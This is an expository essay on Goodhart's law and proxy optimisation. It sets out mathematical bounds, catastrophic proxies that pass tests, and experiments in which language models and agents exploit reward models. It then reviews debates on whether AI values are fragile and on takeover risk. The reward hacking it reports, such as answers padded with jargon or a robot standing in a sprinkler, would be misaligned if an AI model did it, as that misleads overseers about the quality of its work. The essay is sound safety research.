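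K did affect how far apart the outcomes were. For two functions with a correlation of −0.2, Verel and colleagues calculated how many features one must be able to change at once to move through the whole frontier without leaving it. The average rose from 4.3 when K was 2 to 7.1 when K was 10. For comparison, two random outcomes differ on 9 features on average. This fits the large-n results, in which correlation determines how much value is lost and interactions determine how far the optimum moves. Each score is an average of 18 contributions, so the Gaussian rule should hold approximately here too, and the expected retained value should be close to ρ whatever K is.

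Interactions also make the frontier harder to find. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives*, counted the outcomes that no single change can improve on one function without making the other worse. A search that makes one change at a time and accepts only mutual improvements gets stuck at these outcomes. With K = 4 and a correlation of −0.9 between the two functions, there were 82,093 of them, nearly a third of all outcomes, but at a correlation of 0.9 there were only 672. Raising K from 2 to 10 at a correlation of 0.9 increased the number from 192 to 6,048.

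*Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) examined how the frontier is related to the peaks of the separate functions. The study used exhaustive search over 18 features, with K from 1 to 4 and 50 landscapes per setting. It grouped frontier outcomes into clusters by joining any two that differed on one feature. With four functions, 95.6 per cent of frontier outcomes were in clusters that contained at least two outcomes and included a peak of one of the functions.

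With four uncorrelated functions, the ruggedness of the functions had no correlation with the number of frontier outcomes, but had a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of separate clusters those outcomes formed. Greater ruggedness therefore split the frontier into more pieces without making it larger.

These results suggest keeping a list of u's peaks, not just the highest one, when maximising u but also caring about v. A slightly lower peak may score much higher on v, and small changes around it may lead to other good compromises. However, the evidence comes from small landscapes with few interactions, and the share of frontier outcomes in such clusters fell as K rose.

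## What agreement on typical outcomes guarantees about the optimum

The Gaussian rule gives an average over randomly drawn functions. Someone who has compared a particular u with v on some outcomes wants a guarantee for that pair. How strong the guarantee can be depends mainly on whether u and v are close at every feasible outcome or only at most of them.

### Close at every outcome

Suppose u is within ε of v at every feasible outcome. Let p be u's optimum and q be v's optimum. Then

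v(p) ≥ u(p) − ε, because the functions are close at p

u(p) ≥ u(q), because p is u's optimum

u(q) ≥ v(q) − ε, because the functions are close at q

Together these give v(p) ≥ v(q) − 2ε, so maximising u instead of v lowers v by at most 2ε. The proof works for any number of features, any feasible set and any number of peaks.

In the example of the six flats, u and v differ by the score for quiet, which is always between −3 and 3. The tenant can therefore lose at most 6. The actual loss is 4, because the agent prefers the High Street flat to the Courtyard by 2, which is subtracted from the 6.

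The bound implies that a loss of L requires u and v to differ by at least L/2 at u's optimum or at v's. The commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post relied on this argument in calling Goodhart's law a problem of generalisation, not approximation. Harmful proxies are accurate in familiar conditions but badly wrong somewhere else, since a proxy that is only slightly wrong everywhere does little harm.

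The points where u and v disagree need not be exotic. In the example with 100 goods, both functions are plain sums, and the typical gap between them is about 0.06. The gap is 1 at u's optimum, which is unusual only in how lopsided the spending is.

A large gap doesn't always cause a loss, either. Adding a large constant to v doesn't move its optimum, and even errors that vary without bound can be harmless, as the light-tailed errors were for someone choosing from a list.

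### Close at most outcomes

Nobody can check that a machine's utility function agrees with the human one on every outcome when there are 2^100 of them. Cross and colleagues ask what happens if the two agree on most outcomes. In their model, researchers train a machine, test whether its utility function u resembles the human utility function v, and deploy the machine if it passes. The machine then optimises the world for u.

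They define an optimiser broadly. It starts from a probability distribution over outcomes and has a level of power k. At k = 0, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of u never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes where u is arbitrarily close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(ku) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

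A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, eventually brings the expected value of v to its lowest possible level. This definition is demanding because it excludes proxies that have this effect under only some optimisers.

In the finite version there are N outcomes, all values lie between 0 and 1, and u may differ from v on at most a fraction β of the outcomes. If v never reaches 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/N. In that case u can equal 1 at the outcome where v is lowest and match v everywhere else. If β is below 1/N, u cannot differ from v on even one outcome, so the two functions are identical.

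A catastrophic u must disagree with v on more outcomes when more of them are perfect. Suppose m outcomes have a v of 1 and v takes at least three different values. If u agreed with v on one perfect outcome, that outcome would be among u's optima, and some optimiser would settle there. A catastrophic u must therefore undervalue all m perfect outcomes and overvalue a terrible one, so β is at least (m + 1)/N. If one outcome in a hundred is perfect, u must differ from v on slightly more than 1 per cent of all outcomes. Satiation therefore helps here, as it did when a budget had many perfect divisions and agreement became easier.

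Cross and colleagues illustrate the case without perfect outcomes with a machine that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Setting | Human value, v | Machine's value, u |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine agrees with the humans on three of the four settings but chooses the crash. If all four settings are equally likely, the retained value is −1.25.

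With only four settings, a tester would notice the disagreement, because the correlation between the two columns is −0.13. But 20 switches have about a million settings. If v varied as much over those as it does over these four, a single disagreement of this size would leave a correlation of about 0.999996, and a test of 10,000 random settings would have about a 1 per cent chance of including the one where the columns disagree.

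### The thin spike

The second theorem shows that continuity doesn't rule out catastrophic proxies, even though a continuous u can't be right at one outcome and completely wrong at the next. Outcomes are points of a cube with n features between 0 and 1, and u and v are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers draw outcomes at random from some probability density, and u passes if the chance of a gap larger than α between u and v is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every v and every positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

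They build the proxy in four steps.

1. Copy v, but trim off its extremes, so that nothing scores above 1 − λ or below λ. If λ is at most half of α, the test does not register the change. Trimming ensures that v's own optimum no longer scores 1.
2. Find an outcome b where v is 0. Inside a small ball around b, let u rise steadily to 1 at b itself.
3. Add a similar dip to 0 around some other outcome, because u has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1.
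4. Shrink both balls until the chance of sampling a point in either of them is less than β.

Now u is highest at b and nowhere else, and b is the worst outcome there is.

The theorem holds even with one feature, but the spike has to be narrow there, whereas in high dimensions it can be wide. Suppose the testers sample the cube uniformly and b is at its centre. The ball of radius 1/2 around b touches every face of the cube. It fills 79 per cent of the cube in two dimensions, 0.25 per cent in ten, and a fraction of 2 × 10^−70 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the spike can therefore be as wide as the cube and still escape every test anyone could run. Requiring u to be smooth would exclude such a spike only if the requirement ruled out even fairly gentle slopes.

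As with tradeoff proxies, Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they describe their construction as not particularly natural. Calculating that probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple functions, since machine learning seems to favour them too. But the answer depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make catastrophe arbitrarily likely or unlikely.

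The theorem shows that passing a test of this form doesn't prove that a machine is safe to give unlimited power. A developer also needs some reason to think that u has no spike, and the theorem doesn't establish how good such reasons can be.

### What sampling can and can't see

The spike is an artificial case, but ordinary optima are hard to sample too. If v is linear on a ball of outcomes with 100 features, the outcomes where v is within 5 per cent of its maximum fill about 4 × 10^−53 of the ball. Those where v reaches at least half its maximum fill about four parts in a hundred million, so testers who compare u with v on a million random outcomes would probably see none of them.

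This did no harm on the ball, where the correlation equals the retained value. But that result depended on knowing that both functions were linear. With 100 features, 101 suitably chosen outcomes are enough to work out every weight of a linear function, and therefore its value anywhere. Without some knowledge of the functions' form, we can't infer anything about the best outcome from even a million mediocre ones.

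The same geometry makes the optimum hard to find. Polyak and Shcherbakov describe a function on a ball of radius 100 that, when turned into a maximisation problem, has two peaks at opposite ends. It slopes gently up to 0.5 at one end. At the other end it rises to 1, but only within the last unit of distance. With 15 features, this region is of the order of 10^−15 of the ball's volume. A standard search, such as one that climbs from many random starting points, will almost certainly finish at the lower peak, with half the maximum value.

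An optimiser that tries random outcomes is therefore about as unlikely to find a spike as the testers were. The danger comes from optimisers that reach extreme outcomes in some other way, such as the one that set the amounts of the 100 goods directly. The Boltzmann optimiser is another. If the crash scored 1 and each of the other million settings scored 0.9, a power of k = 139 would give the crash an even chance of being chosen. With 100 switches, k = 693 would be enough, although random search would need about 10^30 tries. The theorem of Cross and colleagues sends k to infinity, so it does not address which real systems have this kind of power.

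### Low average error

People who train reward models usually measure the average error, not the share of outcomes where the error is large. A low enough average error limits the loss. If the rarest outcome has probability c, and the average gap between u and v is at most c × ε, then no gap can exceed ε, and the loss is at most 2ε.

The size of c makes this guarantee hard to use. With a million equally likely outcomes, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.00000005. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a similar limit applies in general to learned reward functions in reinforcement learning. A sufficiently low error on the training distribution guarantees a small loss, but for any fixed error, however low, some distributions still allow a large one.

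### A guarantee that depends on distance

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose traffic simulation ended with blocked on-ramps, avoid this problem by studying behaviour near a baseline rather than at the optimum. They ask how much v is guaranteed to improve if the optimiser stays near that baseline, over which u and v have correlation ρ.

The distance they use is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each outcome, divide its new probability by its baseline probability. The χ² divergence is the variance of this ratio over the baseline. It is 0 if nothing has changed and infinite if the optimiser visits something that the baseline never does. With gains measured in baseline standard deviations,

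gain in v ≥ (gain in u − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

To prove the bound, we scale u and v to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the baseline, so u − ρv has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new distribution can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the gain in u minus ρ times the gain in v is at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

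*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sharpens this to

gain in v ≥ ρ × (gain in u) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (gain in u)²)

Some v with correlation ρ attains this bound exactly, so improving it requires knowing more about v. The bound comes from the same split as the Gaussian rule, v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)w, except that w is now only uncorrelated with u over the baseline rather than independent of it. As a result, w can be low exactly where the optimiser selects.

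To see how much these bounds guarantee, suppose u is normally distributed over the baseline, ρ is 0.9, and the optimiser keeps only the fraction f of outcomes with the highest u. Then χ² is 1/f − 1.

| Outcomes kept | Gain in u | Gain in v if scores are jointly normal | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
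| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

As selection becomes stricter, the guaranteed gain in v first rises, then falls until a loss is possible, even though v may keep rising. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting the top half or the top tenth guarantees a gain, but selecting the top hundredth does not.

Agreement on typical outcomes guarantees almost nothing about the optimum. For the best of a million equally likely outcomes, √χ² is about 1,000, while u is only about 4.9 standard deviations above average. There, v is guaranteed to be better than at baseline only if the correlation is above 0.99998. For outcomes that never occur under the baseline, even a perfect correlation guarantees nothing, because v can take any value there.

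### Experiments with a limit on distance

The bound suggests training by maximising u minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments: the traffic and pandemic simulators, a simulator of diabetes patients, a small grid world, and a language model. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward is health, and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.

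They compared two kinds of limit. The usual kind limits how much the machine's actions differ from the baseline's in each situation. The other limits how much the two differ in how often they reach each combination of situation and action. The choice matters a great deal for the diabetes patients, because a machine that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the baseline, but the small reductions add up until patients' glucose is far outside the healthy range.

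The next table gives retained values, with the baseline as the average and training on the true reward as the maximum.

| Environment | No limit | Limit on actions (KL) | Limit on situations and actions (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −41 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pandemic | −1.8 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Diabetes | −18 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Tomatoes | −1.3 | 0.18 | 1.24 |

(The last figure is above 1 because training on the true reward did not find the best policy.)

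These improvements are large, but they somewhat overstate what a designer could expect. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure v can't choose it that way. The theory also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even though some policy beats the baseline on both rewards. In those environments, the method prevents harm but may achieve nothing else. The pandemic results are fairly close to this, since the best limit of any kind reached only 0.21.

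For the language model, a large reward model represented the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The baseline scored 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a limit lowered the score to 9.16, while optimising it under a limit raised the score to 16.81 (KL) and 16.94 (χ²). The researchers give no score for training on the true reward, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the large model too.

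### Learned rewards under pressure

Leo Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step, so a "gold" reward model stands in for v. The researchers train a proxy model on labels from the gold model, then optimise the proxy and track the gold score. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. One simple method is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. As *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes, the divergence is then at most ln n − (n − 1)/n for any proxy, which is about 4.5 for 256 answers.

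With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score rises at first, peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, though, so the data support a rise and a fall more than they support this particular curve.

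The Gaussian rule explains the rise, since the best of n normal scores grows roughly like √(2 ln n), and so like d. It doesn't explain the fall, because under that rule v never declines on average when ρ is positive. The errors of real reward models must therefore behave differently at the highest scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier researchers mostly took the proxy as given and didn't ask how much divergence the preference data behind it can support.

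Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025 for methods that select among generated answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions, using as the proxy a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score, which came from a different set of medical questions, rose with the proxy until about step 240, where it peaked at 31.2 per cent. It then fell to about 28 per cent while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The medical loss is modest, and stopping at step 240 would have avoided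 it, but the proxy alone did not show when to stop.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a small model trained on legal questions got worse immediately. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero throughout training, so the two hardly agreed even on typical answers, and the decline is not an example of good agreement breaking down at the extreme. Checking ρ on ordinary answers might have revealed the problem before serious optimisation began.

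No such check would have been enough for the medical model, whose proxy and gold scores improved together for 240 steps. In that case, one has to keep measuring v as the optimiser moves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research that does this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback. Retraining slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

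## Whether human values and their rivals behave like random functions

Most of the examples so far used functions chosen to illustrate a point. In the argument behind much of this work, v is what people value and u is the goal of whatever ends up shaping the future. How u and v are related is partly an empirical question.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky expects any future that lacks "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" to be dull, and its loss to be something nobody would mourn. (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) A good future need not look familiar to us, and he would count a galactic civilisation of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures as things going well.

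Besides the mind without boredom, Yudkowsky describes one that values human feelings but not what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he is not sure that such a mind is possible. He claims that leaving out any one of several parts of human value would destroy all value, but he does not claim this of every part.

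These minds share almost all human values, so their utility functions are nothing like random draws. The 1/N argument fits the essay's other example, a machine that fills the universe with paperclips and shares no human values. For the first kind of mind, the conclusion requires a v that collapses when one factor is missing, as a product does. In both cases, it also requires a strong optimiser and a standard by which the result is poor. People who reject the conclusion usually reject only one of these premises.

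### Which utility functions are likely

The essay says that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found. In the comments, Yudkowsky compared trusting such a mind to holding a random lottery ticket, because the space is big, the target is small and the aim is poor. One commenter objected that the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to sample from the possible functions. Another wanted to give more weight to the minds that would win an evolutionary competition.

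Yudkowsky's estimates in that discussion depended on how a mind originated. For an evolved alien species, he rated the chance of something like pleasure and pain as high, of human-like boredom as medium, and of a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving software, he rated the same three chances as medium, low and low.

The premise is still in use. *IABIED Book Review*, about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists as one of the core arguments that a superintelligence would by default have strange, alien values. Whether this is true depends largely on how far training on human writing and judgements makes a machine's values less alien than a random draw.

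### Simple functions have simple optima

Dingle gives a general reason to expect more agreement than 1/N. His argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

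Suppose an outcome is a string of n yes-or-no features. The following program finds the outcome that ranks r-th by a function f:

1. List every outcome in the feasible set.
2. Calculate f for each one.
3. Sort the outcomes from best to worst, keeping ties in their original order.
4. Print the r-th outcome.

The program needs only a description of the set, a description of f and the number r. So, if n is given,

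complexity of the r-th best outcome ≤ complexity of the set + complexity of f + complexity of r + a constant

The running time doesn't matter, even if it exceeds the age of the universe. The set of all strings of length n is simple, although most of its members are not. If f is simple too, the optimum must be simple, since r is 1. For example, when f counts the ones in a string, the optimum is the string of n ones.

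Very few outcomes are simple, since at most 2ᵏ − 1 programs are shorter than k bits and so fewer than 2ᵏ outcomes have a complexity below k. Two simple functions both have their optima in this small group, and Dingle estimates the chance that they share an optimum as one divided by the group's size. This estimate assumes that all simple outcomes are equally likely to be optima. If some are more likely than others, as the corners with wide cones were, the chance is higher.

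He gives the sphere as an example from nature. It has the smallest surface area for its volume, which minimises heat loss, and mathematicians also believe that it packs less densely than any other convex shape.

The size of the group depends on the constant, which is unknown and varies with the programming language. A program that lists all strings, scores them and prints the best takes perhaps 50 characters in an ordinary language, or 400 bits. Writing out an outcome with 100 features takes about 100 bits, so the bound excludes no outcomes of that size. With 1,000 features, it would exclude nearly all outcomes but still leave up to 2^400 candidates. The chance of agreement would then rise from one in 10^301 to one in 10^120, which is still too small to expect agreement.

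Dingle points out that the argument applies equally to the worst outcome. If f is simple, so is −f, and the optimum of −f is the worst outcome by f. For example, the sphere is the shape that loses the least heat, and it is also believed to be the worst shape for filling a crate. Simplicity therefore makes both exact agreement and exact opposition more likely than for random functions. For linear functions on a cube, if u and −u are equally likely, the expected retained value is still 0.

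Finally, the bound is tight only for simple functions. Dingle's example of a complex one is the problem of assigning n people to n jobs, where describing how well each person suits each job usually takes a number of bits proportional to n². Yudkowsky thinks human values are also complex. If so, Dingle's argument can even support him, because a simple u has a simple optimum. If every good future is too complex for a short program to produce, no simple u has a good future as its optimum.

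That would be a strong assumption about good futures, because a future can have low complexity in this sense without being dull. A short program can print the digits of π, which look random, and simple physical laws acting on a simple starting state might produce a rich history.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The choice of language also matters if training favours simple utility functions. Cross and colleagues used a short construction to show how this choice can make catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible.

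One way to assign probabilities to utility functions is to generate a program by flipping a coin for each bit, then give each function the probability that the program produces it. Functions with short programs are then the most likely. But the probabilities also depend on the programming language. Suppose a language runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program if the first ten flips are all heads, and otherwise outputs a fixed catastrophic proxy that passes the researchers' test. This language can still express everything an ordinary one can, but the proxy has a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. Discarding every function that fails the test only raises its share. If the built-in proxy were harmless instead and also passed the test, the probability of catastrophe would be at most 1/1,024.

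A language with one catastrophic function built in is contrived. In an ordinary language, the spiked copy of v needs extra instructions to create the spike, and every extra bit halves its probability, so the copy is far less likely than v. But if v is complex, v is very unlikely too. Most of the probability goes to the shortest functions that pass the test, and these may be versions of v that omit something the test hardly varied. For example, they might omit boredom if the test never included a future of endless repetition.

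More data may be of limited help. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes the standard reply to the problem of language, that different simplicity priors converge as data accumulate. This convergence is in their predictions about data of the same kind. If two utility functions agree on every outcome in the data, the data don't change the odds between them, however many outcomes there are. A reader of the work by Cross and colleagues also doubted that simplicity is the right assumption, since a function learned from a huge amount of data might be about as complex as the data.

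### Sums of correlated items

Statisticians have a separate reason to expect agreement. In 1938 Samuel Wilks studied scores that add up many items, such as exam answers. He showed that if the items are positively correlated, two sums with different positive weights become almost perfectly correlated as the number of items grows.

Suppose there are n items with equal variance, every pair has correlation r, and the two sets of weights are independent and positive. Let c be the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. The earlier formula for the correlation of two linear functions then gives, for large n,

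ρ ≈ (1 − r + rn) / (c(1 − r) + rn)

For weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, c is 4/3.

| Items | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

If the items are uncorrelated, ρ stays at 3/4, the value found earlier for positive weights. Any positive r moves ρ towards 1, because both sums come to measure whatever makes the items rise and fall together.

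Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that equally weighted sums of variables predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges did, and that even random weights did well if their signs were right. Choosing the right variables and knowing the direction of their effects mattered much more than the exact weights. By analogy, two minds that care about the same hundred things might hardly disagree, even if they weight them differently.

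When two utility functions are highly correlated, choosing from a list by one gives a good result by the other. Suppose an admissions office ranks 1,000 applicants by one sum and a professor ranks them by another, and the scores are jointly normal with ρ = 0.99. By the professor's standard, the office's favourite scores on average 99 per cent as high as the best applicant. This result does not carry over to someone who can set the items in the sums directly.

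In the earlier example with 100 goods, a random total divided at random gives any two goods a correlation of about 0.2, because a larger budget buys more of everything. With independent weights between 0 and 1, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.99. At the optimum, v depends on the limit:

| Limit on the 100 goods | Average share of v's maximum at u's optimum |
|---|---|
| A separate maximum for each good | 100% |
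| The squares of the amounts add up to at most 1 | about 75% |
| The amounts add up to at most 1 | about 50% |

When each good has its own maximum, both functions are highest with every good at its maximum, so they share an optimum. Under the ordinary budget, maximizing u again puts everything into one good. The retained value is about a third on average, and in about one case in four, u's optimum scores lower on v than a random outcome.

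The statistical argument also requires two minds to share a list of items and agree on whether each has positive or negative value. Most humans plausibly do, but humans and a paperclip maximiser don't.

### What counts as slightly wrong

In 2019 Katja Grace questioned whether small errors would be so harmful. She pointed out that the usual examples omit a whole component of value, much as a person listing the features of a face might forget nostrils. Machines that learn from pictures make different mistakes, and the faces they generate almost never lack a nose. She expected learned values to be wrong in a similarly mild way.

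The comparison is imperfect because a face generator produces typical faces and does not search for the most face-like image possible. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a closer test, finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. Chris Olah and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2017, and found that freely adjusting an image to excite a network's neurons produced noise and meaningless fine patterns. In 2019, however, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable objects by maximising the scores of classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Whether optimising for a learned concept produces a recognisable example seems to depend on how the machine learned the concept.

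John Wentsworth replied to Grace that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions that seem nearly the same to a person might be far apart for a machine, or vice versa.

Yudkowsky has described changing a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness a little at a time, and expects value to fall rapidly. The specification has 8,000 bits, so there are 8,000 ways to change a single bit. Changing one bit might alter only the last digit of a minor weight, or it might turn a plus into a minus and reverse the whole function.

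Wentsworth also sketched a model in which v is approximately a parabola near its peak. If h is the curvature in some direction, moving a distance d from the peak in that direction lowers v by hd²/2. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another.

| Size of the error | Loss when h = 100 | Loss when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum moves by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| The slope of u is off by 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

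If a small error means a small movement of the optimum, the sharply curved direction is the fragile one. But an error of 1 in the slope moves the optimum by 1/h, which is 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one, so for slope errors the flat direction is the fragile one. Whether v is robust or fragile depends on which kind of error its makers are likely to make.

Rohin Shah replied to Wentsworth that machine learning is good at learning measures of similarity, and that a vision model trained on rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentsworth agreed about trees but not about values, and added that nobody could check the result. Much of their disagreement arose because Shah was predicting what would happen while Wentsworth wanted a guarantee, so both could be right.

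### Do humans pass the test?

In 2024, Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to people. He describes the formal case for fragility roughly as follows: u and v are correlated across ordinary outcomes, but an extreme search goes far beyond them, to where the correlation breaks down and v is no better than at a random point. He adds that the argument needs a better account of when the correlation breaks down. The earlier results provide part of that account for scores on a list. With independent heavy-tailed errors, v can fall back to its average, but with jointly normal scores it keeps a fraction ρ of the maximum.

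The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would gladly repeat the best experience forever, or live in a simulation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering, so two groups that think alike in most ways would choose entirely different universes. Even two classical utilitarians might define perfect happiness slightly differently. If such slight differences destroy nearly all value, most people are paperclip maximisers by each other's standards. Carlsmith goes further and imagines someone who trusts only their present self, because even reading a book might change their values.

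One response is that humans would agree if they thought long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another is to accept that few people could safely hold unlimited power. A third is to doubt that slight differences in values are so destructive. Carlsmith's argument doesn't establish which is right, but anyone who applies the fragility argument to machines but not to humans has to explain why.

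### Goals that leave room for others

The form of the functions may matter more than how similar they are. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined people who each want plenty of tasty food and do not care whether anyone else starves. Their utility functions have nothing in common, but a machine that feeds everyone satisfies them all, as long as there is enough food and nobody's appetite is unlimited.

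Carlsmith compares the goals "make at least one paperclip" and "maximise paperclips". Achieving the first leaves nearly all the universe's resources free, but an agent with that goal could keep using resources to make success more certain, like the machine that kept refilling its cauldron. A little concern for other people's values would give it a reason to stop.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and values its own project in proportion to the amount x that it spends on it. It also gives a small weight w to v:

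u = x + w × v

If v rises from 0 to 1 in proportion to its share of the budget, the agent gives it nothing unless w is above 1. Now suppose v rises from 0 to 1 over the first millionth of the budget and then stops. Giving that millionth to v is worth w to the agent, while giving it to the agent's own project is worth 0.000001, so v reaches its maximum whenever w is above 0.000001. With a universe-sized budget, humans could easily be in this position if they wanted only long and happy lives on one planet. People whose values are linear in resources would still get almost nothing.

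The omissions described in Yudkowsky's essay weaken this hope. If the agent's idea of v leaves out consciousness, it will spend the millionth on something people do not value at all. Generosity helps only if the agent is right about what others want, or lets them decide.

### How hard anything optimises

Alex Turner complained in his review of the debate with Grace that the participants were answering different questions. He treats fragility as sensitivity, or how much the value of the future changes when the goals of those who shape it change slightly. This sensitivity depends on what the goals are part of. A small error in the goals of a machine that takes over the world and maximises u will lead to a different future than the same error in a cautious machine, or in many machines that people keep correcting.

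Turner also observes that Yudkowsky never says in his essay that anyone will build a maximiser. Later retellings are less clear on this point. The summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile* describes building an AI and getting everything right except for one thing. This is a claim about engineering, and it needs further premises about how the machine works.

One cautious design is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend exploring. It starts with a reference distribution of actions and picks at random from the fraction f that score highest on u. An action with a reference probability of p then has a probability of at most p/f of being picked. In the railway example with about a million settings, a machine that maximises u always chooses the crash, while a quantiliser that uses the top 1 per cent chooses it about once in 10,000 times.

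The guarantees for keeping a fraction of the outcomes also apply to quantilisers, but a quantiliser scores lower on average than a machine that picks the best outcome. If u is normally distributed, the top 1 per cent averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. Repetition also weakens the protection. A machine that quantilises separately at each of ten steps, with f at 1 per cent, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^20 times as likely as before.

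In 2022 Turner made a more basic objection, that an agent can care about something without searching for the global maximum of anything. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One has come to value hard work, while the other looks for the plan his mother would rate highest and so has a reason to find plans that fool her. The first child never searches for her mistakes, so he does not need her judgement to be right about every conceivable plan.

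In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Wei Dai described a program that picks A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices. Another commenter replied that a utility function can fit them if it also depends on which options were offered. That is true, but every possible behaviour, including doing nothing, then maximises some function. Calling an agent a maximiser in this sense therefore does not imply that it will push anything people care about to an extreme.

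The opposing view is that any sufficiently intelligent agent with goals will optimise to extremes. An agent that sees a better plan by its own standards has a reason to take it, and a mild agent may lose out to less mild competitors. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but notes that the amount of optimisation pressure needed to produce a bad outcome depends on how much the agent's values differ from ours. Even a mild paperclip maximiser makes little that humans value, but a machine with a slightly distorted idea of being helpful, harmless and honest may behave well except under extreme pressure.

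A machine's power matters as well as its goals. Grace asks whether a machine's influence would grow faster than people's ability to correct it. She points out that companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, but laws and social pressure restrain them. Carlsmith suggests that many of the fears apply to any mind that takes control of everything, and that people live together partly because no one has that much power. In geometric terms, rivals and laws shrink the feasible set, which keeps many extreme optima out of reach. But Carlsmith warns that a balance among many machines is little comfort if none of them cares about people.

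### Poor compared with what

People who agree about u and how hard it would be optimised could still disagree about whether the result was nearly worthless, because some might compare it with the best feasible future and others with the present. Grace thought that people might recognise an imperfect machine's future as a wondrous utopia, though not the best they could have designed. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, the present world 10^−12 and the machine's future 0.001. The machine's future then loses 99.9 per cent of the possible value but is a billion times better than the present.

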